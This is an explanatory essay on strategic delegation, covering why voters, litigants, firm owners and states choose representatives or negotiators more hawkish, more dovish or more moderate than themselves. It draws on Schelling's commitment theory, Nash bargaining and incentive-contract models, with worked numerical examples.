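# Why voters and states choose representatives more hawkish or extreme than themselves

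## Voters, delegates and the difference between them

Strategic delegation means choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own in order to change what other people do. Economists worked out the idea in the 1950s for bargains over wages, prices and tariffs. Political scientists have since used it to explain how voters choose legislators, how states choose leaders and whom governments send to negotiate treaties.

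The idea may help explain why elected politicians are often out of line with the people who chose them. *Who Represents Whom* (Klumpp 2006) cites several studies that found this in the US Congress. The gap is puzzling if a representative's job is to do what voters want, because voters should then prefer the candidate who wants the same things they do. Some of the gap may be a failure of representation, but voters may also have chosen some of it for good reason.

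The *principal* is the person, electorate or state on whose behalf someone else acts. The *delegate* is whoever acts for the principal, whether an elected representative, a negotiator, a hired agent or a machine. Suppose a woman is suing another driver after a road accident. She dreads court and would privately accept a modest offer. If she hires a lawyer who feels as she does, she makes a *sincere choice*, meaning that she picks the available delegate whose aims are closest to her own. She could instead hire a lawyer who would rather go to trial than damage a reputation for never settling cheaply. This lawyer is a *biased delegate*, one who weighs gains and costs differently from the principal. If she hires the tough lawyer because the other driver's insurer will then offer more, she is delegating strategically. If the insurer had fixed its offer in advance, the same choice would have gained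 her nothing and might have lost her a settlement she wanted.

Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, expresses a delegate's bias as a single number, *d*, which can be positive or negative. If a public project is worth *v* to a district, the district's delegate values it at *v* + *d*. A district chooses sincerely when it picks the available candidate whose *d* is closest to zero, and delegates strategically when it deliberately picks a different *d*. In a negotiation, a *hawk* is a delegate who concedes less readily than the principal would, and a *dove* is one who concedes more readily.

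### Positions, walk-away values and equilibrium

Much of the theory places policies, such as a tax rate or the size of an army, on a line. Each voter has an ideal point on the line and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. Suppose five voters have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The voter at 4 is the *median voter*, with equal numbers on either side. In a vote between 4 and 6, the voters at 1, 3 and 4 prefer 4. If the choice is between 4 and 3, the voters at 4, 6 and 9 prefer 4. No other position can beat 4. Theorists can therefore represent a whole district by its median voter, as Harstad does. The result holds for a single dimension, but when several issues are in play at once, there is usually no voter whose position is unbeatable in this way.

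The central quantity in bargaining is the *walk-away value*, the least a bargainer will accept before preferring no deal. Bebchuk and Guzman (1996) give the example of a lawsuit in *How Would You Like to Pay for That?* A plaintiff expects a court to award her $1,000, but a trial would cost her $250 in hourly legal fees, so her walk-away value is $750. A defendant who can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer exactly that. If her lawyer instead takes a fixed share of whatever she recovers, a trial costs her nothing extra, so the defendant has to offer her the full $1,000. In the example, the lawyer earns $50 from the settlement under either contract, so the plaintiff ends up with $950 instead of $700.

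Usually neither side can dictate the last offer. The standard way to predict the outcome is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their walk-away values. Nash derived it from four conditions:

- the parties leave no possible gain unclaimed;
- swapping the parties' names does not change the division;
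- the units in which their satisfaction is measured do not matter;
- removing deals they would not have chosen makes no difference.

When the parties are dividing money and each values an extra dollar the same no matter how much they already have, the solution splits the surplus equally.

Suppose a trial would cost the defendant $250 as well, so he would pay up to $1,250 to avoid one. If the plaintiff's floor is $750, the surplus is $500 and they settle at $1,000. If her floor is $1,000, the surplus shrinks to $250 and they settle at $1,125. In general, a floor of *a* and a ceiling of *b* give a price of (*a* + *b*)/2. Each dollar added to the floor therefore adds fifty cents to the price, until the floor passes the ceiling and there is no deal. Bebchuk and Guzman get the same prices on average by assuming that each side is equally likely to make the final offer.

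The remaining tool is *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party could gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin imagine two people in court over $100, each of whom can disclose damaging information or hide it. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide, each spends $15 uncovering some of what the other withheld and ends up with $35. If only one hides, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. Hiding pays better whatever the opponent does, so both hide, and each ends up with $15 less than if both had disclosed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory.

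### The ally principle

Under what political scientists call the *ally principle*, people should choose the delegate most like themselves. Suppose legislators whose ideal point is 0 must delegate a decision to an official who knows more than they do about the effects of policies. The official uses that knowledge to bring about her own preferred outcome, *y*. The legislators' loss is the distance between *y* and 0, so they can reduce it only by appointing someone whose ideal point is closer to 0.

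According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, the ally principle requires candidates who are fully informed and differ only in their positions. If they also differ in ability, a principal may do better with a capable candidate whose position is further from the principal's own than with an incompetent one whose position is closer. Jo credits this qualification to earlier work, including Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), *Spatial Models of Delegation*.

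Field evidence for the rule is limited, despite its prominence in the theory. Nobody has a good measure of what agencies want, so most researchers compare periods when one party controls both the legislature and the executive with periods of divided control, assuming that allies are easier to find under unified control. According to Jo's review, one study of major acts of Congress after the Second World War found less delegation under divided government, as the rule predicts, but another, of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996, found no association between divided government and delegation.

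The rule also depends on the delegate deciding alone. Jo shows this with an agency of two people. A civil servant drafts the policy, and the agency's head may redraft it, but redrafting takes time and effort. Suppose the legislators' ideal policy is 0, the civil servant's is 6, and the head redrafts only if the draft is more than 2 from her own ideal. If the legislators appoint a head at 0, a perfect ally, the civil servant drafts a policy of 2 and the head lets it stand. If they appoint a head at −2, the civil servant can go no further than 0, so the legislators get their ideal policy.

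The exception to the ally principle arises when a third party adjusts to whoever has been put in charge. In Jo's case the third party is a subordinate, but it may also be the opposing side in a lawsuit, a foreign government or the other members of a legislature. In the best-known version, Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by sending someone less able or less willing to give way. Opponents can do the same. In Jones's (1989) model, from *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, each side picks its own negotiator. Both choose someone unlike themselves unless the two sides have identical tastes, and often both do worse than if they had bargained in person.

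### Drift, expertise and blame

People delegate for many reasons besides strategic advantage, as Kockesen and Ok (2004) acknowledge in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. A gap between voters and their representative is therefore weak evidence of strategy by itself. One test is whether voters would still want the gap if everyone else's behaviour were fixed. Voters who chose strategically would not, because the whole benefit of the gap comes from how others react to it.

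*Drift* is a delegate's pursuit of their own aims after appointment. The principal never wanted a gap between her aims and the delegate's, but one can open because she cannot watch everything the delegate does. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, treats this imperfect monitoring as a basic feature of the relation between a manager and an employee, or between Congress and the bureaucracy.

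A fee contract that serves a client's strategy can also make the lawyer drift from the client's interests. In Bebchuk and Guzman's example, a lawyer who takes a share of the award strengthens the client's bargaining position. Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato (2024), in *Contingency Fee Conflicts*, argue that the same kind of contract gives lawyers too strong an incentive to settle cases that their clients would do better to take to trial. With the figures already given, a lawyer who earns $50 on a $1,000 award has a 5 per cent share. A quick settlement at $600 would bring her $30 for no further work. A trial would bring her $50 but take another 250 hours of her time, worth $250, so she wants to settle even though her client wants to hold out.

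Both accounts can be right, because they make different assumptions about who controls the case. Bebchuk and Guzman expect the strategic benefit to matter most when the client decides whether to accept an offer. When the lawyer decides, they think the benefit is less likely to outweigh the conflict of interest. They also assume that lawyers will not pay clients to accept a low offer, because lawyers want to protect their reputations. The tough lawyer in the road-accident case helps her client only if she stays tough when the offer arrives.

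A principal may also choose a delegate with somewhat different priorities simply for the delegate's expertise. A patient may let a doctor choose a treatment, and a legislature may leave the safety rules for a chemical plant to engineers. The principal accepts the difference to gain the expert's knowledge but would prefer to avoid it, so the ally principle still applies among equally good experts. Simpkins (2022), in *Essays on Delegation and Voter Preferences*, finds this in a model of delegation to experts, and then shows that the principle fails when the motive is kindness. Someone who cares about a companion's wishes without knowing what they are is more willing to hand over the decision to a companion who probably disagrees, even though there is no opponent to influence. In real elections the motives are harder to separate. Voters who choose a retired general may want a hawk whom foreign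 governments will fear, or they may simply think that generals understand war.

A principal may also appoint someone *to take the blame*. A company that hires outside consultants to recommend redundancies may have already decided on the cuts. The managers want someone else to be held responsible for the decision, so the consultants' aims need not differ from their own. Shifting blame also depends on other people's reactions, which experimenters have measured in the laboratory, but it works by changing whom people hold responsible, whereas strategic delegation works by changing what others offer, propose or threaten.

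### Delegates more moderate than their principals

Strategic delegates need not be extremists, and in Klumpp's model of a legislature they are the opposite. Each district elects one member, a randomly chosen member proposes a policy, and all members vote between the proposal and the status quo. Candidates cannot make binding promises about how they will vote, so voters can judge them only by their real preferences.

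Suppose the status quo is 0, three districts have median voters at 1, 4 and 10, and each district elects its median voter. If the member at 10 gets to propose a policy, she needs one more vote. The member at 4 will accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as the status quo is, so the member at 10 proposes 8. This leaves the middle district's median voter no better off than before. If the middle district instead elects someone at 2, that member will accept nothing beyond 4, so the member at 10 has to propose 4, which is what the middle district's median voter wanted. That voter does worse when the member at 2 proposes, because policy then moves only to 2 rather than 4. But if each member is equally likely to propose, policy lands on average 1⅔ from her ideal point, compared with 2⅓ if the delegate shares her views.

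If the three medians were 3.5, 4 and 4.5, there would be no extreme proposals to guard against, and the middle district would do best to elect its own median voter. Klumpp proves more generally that sufficiently similar districts elect their medians, while sufficiently dissimilar ones elect members closer to the status quo than most of their constituents are. He calls such members conservative, meaning reluctant to change things, wherever they fall between left and right. Electing them guards against extreme proposals, but the resulting legislature may be so reluctant to change things that a majority in every district would be better off under a different one.

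Harstad finds that the direction of the bias depends on the voting rule. A delegate who is lukewarm about a project can extract more compensation for supporting it, but a keen one is more likely to be included in the majority that shares out the gains. A lukewarm delegate is therefore more useful when a project needs the consent of nearly everyone, and a keen one when a small majority can make the rest pay.

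Gilson and Mnookin argue for choosing doves in litigation. In the earlier example of two people disputing $100, suppose each hires a lawyer before the case begins. Some lawyers have a public reputation for disclosing information candidly, which they will protect because they need future clients. Each side learns whom the other has hired, and anyone who chose a cooperative lawyer but faces an aggressive one can switch. Hiring a cooperative lawyer is then safe, and if both do it, each gets $50 instead of $35. Both clients gain because their lawyers will resist a temptation that they would have yielded to themselves. This outcome is not guaranteed, however. Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, point out that it is also an equilibrium for both clients to hire aggressive lawyers, whom they call gladiators, because a client who alone switches to a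 cooperative lawyer will only have to switch back.

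## How sending a tougher negotiator can win a better deal

A bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he thought of this idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

In his 1956 essay, Schelling considers bargains in which both sides would prefer many different deals to no deal. For example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. At any price in between, at least one of them could concede more and still prefer the sale to no deal, and both know it. These limits therefore do not determine the price. One side eventually makes the last concession because it expects the other not to move.

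A bargainer who cannot concede any further therefore has an advantage, provided that his opponent knows this and isn't already in the same position. The seller has no reason to believe a buyer who merely announces that he will never pay more than $16,000. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, and the house is worth only $20,000 to him, so he would rather walk away. The seller still prefers $16,000 to no sale, so she accepts. The bet is a *commitment*, a step someone takes to influence others by making his other options impossible or worse for him. It works only if the seller hears of it and cannot pay the third person to cancel it.

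Schelling writes that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". For instance, a government that cannot collect its own taxes may receive foreign aid that donors would refuse a more capable government.

Sending someone else to bargain can help if nobody can change the delegate's instructions in time. If a company's board authorises its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing for more. A delegate with different interests can also help. A motorist settling a claim out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company can, because the company has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

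In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) points out that a business that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer has to hear its debtors' pleas. Extortionists employ thugs and sadists because such people will carry out threats that their employers might not. He argues that it can therefore be rational to choose an irrational delegate.

He illustrates the point with a game between two players, Row and Column. Column chooses I or II, and Row then replies with i or ii. The table also shows what an outsider would receive in each case.

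| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply i | Row 5, Column 3, outsider 2 | Row 0, Column 2, outsider 1 |
| Reply ii | Row 0, Column 4, outsider 1 | Row 1, Column 5, outsider 0 |

If Column chooses II, Row's better reply is ii, which gives Row a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Column foresees this, chooses II and gets 5. Row would like to threaten to answer II with i, but Column would not believe the threat. Now suppose Row irrevocably lets the outsider choose the reply, and the outsider does better with i whatever Column has chosen. Column would then get only 2 from II, so Column chooses I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the outsider's 2 out of this, Row keeps 3, compared with 1 before.

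### Splitting 100

The same logic applies when two sides, A and B, have 100 to divide. Neither gets anything without a deal, so each would accept almost any share if it bargained in person. Instead, each sends a delegate. A's delegate thinks failure is as good as a share of *r*, so refuses anything less. B's delegate likewise refuses anything less than *s*.

If A's share is *x*, A's delegate gains *x* − *r* from the deal and B's delegate gains 100 − *x* − *s*. Nash's bargaining solution makes these two gains equal, so A's share is

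*x* = 50 + (*r* − *s*)/2, provided that *r* + *s* is at most 100.

If the floors add up to more than 100, no division satisfies both delegates. The table gives A's share first.

| | B's floor is 0 | B's floor is 40 | B's floor is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's floor is 0 | 50–50 | 30–70 | 20–80 |
| A's floor is 40 | 70–30 | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| A's floor is 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 | no deal |

If B's floor is 0, A can raise its share from 50 to 70 by sending a delegate with a floor of 40. If B's floor is already 40, the same choice raises A's share from 30 to 50. A gains 20 either way, and so does B by making the same choice. If both do this, they split the sum 50–50 again, but their delegates have only 20 left to bargain over above their floors. If the sum turned out to be 70 instead of 100, these delegates would reach no deal, while two delegates with floors of 0 would have taken 35 each.

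Each side is tempted to go above 40, because a delegate with a floor of 60 wins 60 against one with a floor of 40. But if both sides send delegates with a floor of 60, each gets nothing. A side that knows its opponent has already chosen 60 does best to settle for 40, so each wants to commit first. Any two floors that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, including 90 and 10. Schelling describes the danger of both sides committing with an example of two people who bargain by post, each of whom can sign a binding final offer. Both may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

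The formula applies to delegates whose own interests differ, not to those who merely have instructions. Suppose A's delegate would personally accept any deal but has orders to refuse less than 40. Two negotiators with such preferences would have agreed on 50 anyway, so the order changes nothing. A would have to set the limit at 70 to get 70 this way. A delegate who personally prefers a deal to failure only when it gives A more than 40 also wins 70, because the other side has to offer that delegate something better than failure.

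A principal can create such interests through pay. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, studies contracts that give a delegate a percentage of any deal and a bonus if talks fail. The best contract for the principal combines a small percentage with a high bonus for failure, and the delegate's bargaining skill does not affect which contract is best. For instance, a delegate who earns 5 per cent of A's share, or 2 if there is no deal, will refuse any share below 40. Against an opponent with a floor of 0, this delegate wins 70 and takes 3.5 in pay, which leaves A with 66.5. Schelling had noticed the opposite problem with negotiators paid mainly for reaching an agreement, who do much better with a poor deal than with none.

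### Formal models of biased bargainers

Economists later asked how far bargainers would take this if both sides could do it. Their early models concerned attitudes to risk, which affect Nash's solution as much as walk-away values do. For a risk-averse person, each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, so she has less to gain from holding out for a large share. If she values a share *x* at √*x* and her opponent values a share *x* at *x*, Nash's solution gives her only a third of the good.

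Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, let two bargainers misrepresent these tastes while dividing a single good. Each can overstate or understate their aversion to risk but cannot claim to enjoy it. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, explains that each does best to claim to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other claims, so they split the good equally. The woman who would have received a third therefore gets half. The bargainers in this model act for themselves, but a principal can make the same claim truthfully by sending a delegate who is indifferent to risk.

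The neat result depends on the ban on claiming to enjoy risk. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, reports that Burtraw allowed a wider range of claims in 1992 and found many equilibria. Gómez also lifts the ban. In his version of the example, the risk-averse bargainer could get anything from a quarter to half of the goods, and whoever can commit first chooses the outcome. Much as in the split of 100, the theory explains why each side wants to be tough but not which side will succeed.

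One way to narrow down the possible equilibria is to assume that principals cannot convey their instructions perfectly, as Burtraw (1993) does in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*. He finds a single equilibrium, in which the delegates sometimes fail to agree and have to turn to another procedure, such as arbitration. As the imprecision shrinks towards zero, this equilibrium approaches one of the many that exist when instructions are perfectly precise.

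When bargainers divide several goods, they can also misrepresent which goods they want most. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studies this under a family of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. He proves that even when both bargainers misrepresent their tastes, one possible equilibrium is roughly the division they would reach if they had equal budgets and bought the goods at prices that matched supply and demand.

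Jones comes closer to Schelling's subject, because his principals choose actual negotiators, who then divide two goods. Segendorff notes that the two principals can never both do better by sending negotiators than by bargaining in person. This is because, under Nash's solution, bargaining in person already produces a deal that one principal can improve on only at the other's expense.

Segendorff asks how much power a principal should give a delegate. In his model, two nations each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. If a nation spends *x* on the public good, the satisfaction of one of its citizens is the two nations' total spending on that good plus *θ* ln(1 − *x*), where *θ* measures how much the citizen cares about the private good. A citizen with a *θ* of 0.2 would ideally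 spend 0.8 on the public good, compared with 0.5 for a citizen with a *θ* of 0.5. Each nation's principal chooses a citizen to negotiate.

The table shows what happens when both principals have a *θ* of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Negotiator's *θ* | Each nation's spending on the public good | Each principal's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | none | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
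| Delegates negotiate, but principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates negotiate and also decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Delegates can make a much stronger threat when they also decide what happens if talks fail. Without a deal, a delegate with a *θ* of 0.5 would spend far less on the public good than the principal would. This makes failure worse for the other nation, so its delegate agrees to spend more. When both principals use this threat, they end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

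In a companion essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to give their delegates. In equilibrium they give all of it, even though at least one principal would be better off if neither could delegate. He acknowledges that his results depend on the form of satisfaction he assumes.

### When a hawk helps and when a dove does

Toughness works in these bargains because the other side responds by accepting less, but not every opponent does. Economists worked out the difference by studying firms, where the owner is the principal and the manager is the delegate. Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner may want to pay a manager partly for beating rival firms' profits. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) then compared firms that compete by choosing how much to produce with firms that compete on price.

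Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, use an example in which two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Both make the same good at no cost, and the price is 60 minus their total output. If both managers care only about profit, each firm produces 20, the price is 20 and each firm earns 400. If one owner instead promises the manager a bonus of 12 for every unit sold, that manager raises output to 28. The rival's best response is to cut output to 16, which leaves the price at 16. The first firm then earns 448 and the rival 256. In the experiment, however, participants rarely chose as the theory predicts.

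The bonus raises the first firm's profit only because the rival cuts its output. If the rival had kept producing 20, the price would have fallen to 12 and the first firm would have earned 336, less than it did without the bonus. But the rival's owner has the same incentive to offer a bonus. If both do, each firm produces 24 and earns only 288, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The bias reverses when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms make slightly different products, again at no cost, and each sells 20 units minus its own price plus its rival's price. Managers who care only about profit charge 20, and each firm earns 400. One owner then deducts 15 from the manager's performance score for every unit sold, which makes the manager less eager for sales. The manager raises the price to 30. The rival can charge more without losing customers, so it raises its price to 25. The first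 firm earns 450. If the rival had stayed at 20, the first firm would have earned only 300.

| Who changes the manager's pay | Profits when firms choose quantities | Profits when firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 400 each | 400 each |
| One owner | 448 for that firm, 256 for the rival | 450 for that firm, 625 for the rival |
| Both owners | 288 each | 700 each |

A principal should therefore choose an aggressive delegate when rivals give way to aggression, and a soft one when they match restraint. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when one side doing more leads the other to do less, and *strategic complements* when it leads the other to do more. In both markets, the owner chooses a manager whose behaviour will lead the rival to respond in a way that benefits the owner.

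The same rule explains why the split of 100 favours hawks, since a higher floor on one side leads the other to accept less. It also helps explain why litigants may gain from hiring cooperative lawyers, as Gilson and Mnookin argue, if each side's openness encourages the other's. Soft delegates can harm people outside the bargain, though. Sklivas finds that delegation makes firms that compete on price behave more as if they were colluding, which benefits their owners but harms their customers. When firms choose quantities instead, delegation brings the market closer to perfect competition.

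The strength of the bias also depends on the setting. Fershtman and Judd find that owners stay closer to rewarding profit alone when they set managers' pay before knowing production costs. They move further from it when the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together.

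## What makes the commitment hold: visibility, permanence and loyalty

When firms choose quantities, a sales bonus for the manager pays off only if the rival knows about it, believes the owner will not cancel it, and expects the manager to act on it. A biased delegate therefore helps only if the other side can see the bias (visibility) and the principal cannot undo it (permanence). The delegate must also not harm the principal too much in other ways (loyalty).

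### Visibility

Suppose the rival cannot see the manager's contract but expects it to include the bonus, so it produces 16 as before. The owner's best output against 16 is 22, which earns 484. The bonus would lead the manager to produce 28, which earns only 448, so the owner does better to leave it out. The rival can work this out, so it never cuts its output to 16. Both firms produce 20, as they would without delegation.

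Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that secret contracts in general fail as commitments only when everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and when principal and agent feel the same way about income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically don't hold. For instance, an owner who cannot see how hard a sales manager works may have to pay her a commission to keep her working. Rivals who know this will expect her to chase sales even if they never see her contract.

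Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover can lose its advantage if there is even a slight chance that the other side will misread its commitment. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game like the one below, in which a leader chooses to be tough or mild and a follower then yields or resists. The labels are adapted to bargaining, and the payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

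| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is mild | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, she yields to a tough leader and resists a mild one. The leader therefore chooses to be tough and gets 4.80. Now suppose the follower instead gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that the leader will be tough, she will dismiss any report of mildness as a mistake and yield anyway. But then the leader can get 6.40 by being mild, so she was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader is mild and the follower resists, which gives the leader 3.20.

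Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that there is no good reason to ignore equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of this game, the leader is tough 99 per cent of the time. The follower always yields when the report is "tough" and about 49 per cent of the time when it is "mild". The leader gets 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in nearly all games, including those with more players, at least one outcome of the error-free game approximately survives when errors are small.

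Huck and Müller's experiment supports this reply. In each version of the game, 20 leaders played five rounds against different followers. When reports were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the number of tough leaders rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When reports were wrong 10 per cent of the time, it rose from 7 to 14. With perfect reports it fell from 15 to 14, apparently because the students got bored.

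A follower may also have to spend money or effort to find out what the leader has done. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of looking removes the value of commitment. A follower who is sure what she will find has no reason to look, and if the leader knows she isn't looking, he has no reason to stay tough. But commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational.

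Complete secrecy is a more serious problem than small errors, but *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which even hidden delegation benefits principals who could have acted in person. The benefit depends on whether the delegate is given incentives or direct orders, whether the interaction may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

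Kockesen and Ok argue that the other side can learn something just from seeing that the principal has hired an agent. In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she bargains for herself, she will accept the low offer, so he makes it. She can instead hire an agent under a contract that he cannot see. A weak contract pays the agent for accepting any offer, while a tough one pays for accepting a high offer or refusing a low one.

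If the proposer thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the contract is weak, his best choice is the low offer. In one equilibrium, the responder therefore hires nobody, because she expects him to assume that any agent has a weak contract. Kockesen and Ok find that assumption unreasonable. The responder could have accepted $1 herself, so she would gain nothing by paying an agent to accept it for her. She would hire an agent only to get the high offer, so if she hires one, the proposer should infer that the contract is tough.

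They prove that similar reasoning favours delegation in a large class of games if hiring a delegate is cheap enough and only one side can do so. Koçkesen later extended the analysis of secret contracts to games where both sides can sign them, in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*.

Opponents have less reason to infer that a delegate is tough when people have other reasons to hire one. A litigant who knows no law needs a lawyer even if a tough one would win her no more than a mild one. Opponents may even infer that the delegate is soft. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders with an unobserved delegate got less, because proposers expected the delegate to give way more easily.

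Principals can also lie about having delegated. In an experiment in Sutan and Vranceanu's *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could let a third party decide the offer, but responders could not check whether they had. A significant number of proposers chose the offer themselves and claimed to have delegated the decision.

### Permanence

Even a visible contract fails if the principal can change it when the other side stands firm. Suppose the responder in Kockesen and Ok's example can show the proposer her agent's tough contract, which pays the agent 50 cents. Events might then go as follows:

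1. The responder signs the contract and shows it to the proposer.
2. The proposer makes the low offer anyway.
3. If the agent refuses, the responder gets nothing and owes the agent 50 cents. She therefore offers the agent 60 cents to accept.
4. The agent accepts. The responder keeps 40 cents instead of losing 50, and the agent earns 10 cents more.

A proposer who foresees this will ignore the contract. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not usually stop people from replacing a contract by mutual agreement, so the law is unlikely to help the responder. Kockesen and Ok avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can renegotiate once the game has begun.

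The principal may also change the contract secretly before the other side acts. For example, an owner could publish a contract with a sales bonus and then cancel it privately. If the rival believed the published contract and produced 16, the manager could produce 22 and earn the firm 484. A rival that suspects this will give the published contract no more weight than a secret one.

Commitments can survive if private information gets in the way of renegotiation. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers know the same facts, the contract won't deter the competitor, because they will rewrite it as soon as the competitor enters. If one of them knows something the other doesn't, they may fail to undo the contract completely,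 so it can still deter the competitor.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) ask whether private information can also protect a published contract from secret changes. In their model, a principal publishes a contract and can then secretly renegotiate it with the agent. The agent next learns something that affects the payoffs and can quit. An agent who stays acts at the same time as the rival. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, the published contract may still influence the rival, depending on whether the two sides' actions are strategic substitutes or complements and whether each side's actions help or harm the other.

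Gerratana and Koçkesen themselves study a different obstacle: one party to the contract cannot see what the opponent has done. Their idea also works with the $5 and $1 offers. Suppose the responder bargains in person but has promised a friend $1.10 if she accepts any offer. Accepting the low offer would leave her 10 cents worse off than refusing it, while accepting the high offer would leave her $3.90 better off. After a low offer, she would like the friend to take 50 cents instead, so that both of them gain from her accepting. But the friend cannot see the offer, and the responder would make the same request after a high one. A friend who suspects this will insist on the full $1.10, so the responder's commitment holds. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, however, the commitment fails even though one party cannot see the opponent's move.

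Renegotiation may also be costly in itself. Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* shows that contracts can survive renegotiation if some money is lost whenever the principal makes a side payment to the agent, and more is lost on larger payments. Even if the loss is very small, the principals can write their original contracts so that any change would cost them more than they would gain.

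### Loyalty

A delegate who is tough in one negotiation may be just as tough where the principal would rather avoid a fight. Suppose a trade union's leader negotiates members' pay and also decides alone how to handle their everyday grievances. The pay talks work like the earlier split of 100, with an employer who would accept any share. A leader who refuses any share below *r* therefore wins the members an extra *r*/2. But such a leader also pursues grievances that the members would rather drop, which costs them *r*²/80. This cost is small when the leader is only slightly tougher than the members, but it grows quickly as the difference widens.

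| Lowest share the leader will accept | Gain in pay talks | Loss on grievances | Net gain for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 45 | −15 |

The members do best with a leader who will accept 20. If the leader handled only pay, the members would want someone much tougher. They could hire a separate negotiator for pay, but the employer would have less reason to concede if the members could easily dismiss that person.

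A delegate may also betray the principal in the negotiation itself. Under the tough contract in Kockesen and Ok's example, the agent earns 50 cents for refusing the low offer and nothing for accepting it. The proposer could secretly pay the agent $1 to accept and still keep $4, compared with the $1 he would get from making the high offer. A delegate who cares only about the fee is therefore easy to bribe. It would be harder to bribe someone who hates giving way or has a valuable reputation to protect.

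### Contracts that support cooperation

Delegation can also help both sides cooperate when they can see each other's contracts. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study games in which each principal hires an agent on terms everyone knows. They prove that every *Pareto optimal* outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium when the principals play through agents. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

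In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues use a divorce settlement to illustrate how cooperation can arise. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer who faces a tough one becomes aggressive too, whereas in Gilson and Mnookin's dispute, a client whose cooperative lawyer faced an aggressive one had to change lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore never worse than hiring a tough one, whatever the other spouse does. But both spouses hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, as it is in Gilson and Mnookin's dispute.

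The same approach can raise the profits of the two owners who each earned only 288 because both paid their managers a sales bonus. Suppose that, instead of choosing only the size of the bonus, each owner can have the manager produce 15 if the other manager has the same contract, and 20 otherwise. If both do this, the price is 30 and each firm earns 450. An owner who chooses any other contract can earn at most 400, because the rival then produces 20. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, finds that interdependent contracts like these can support many outcomes, even when principals cannot see everything their agents do.

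Such contracts have to be written so that they don't contradict each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each promise to sell televisions for $50 less than the other, and no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The researchers avoid this problem by making each side's action depend on the other side's commitment instead of the other side's final action.

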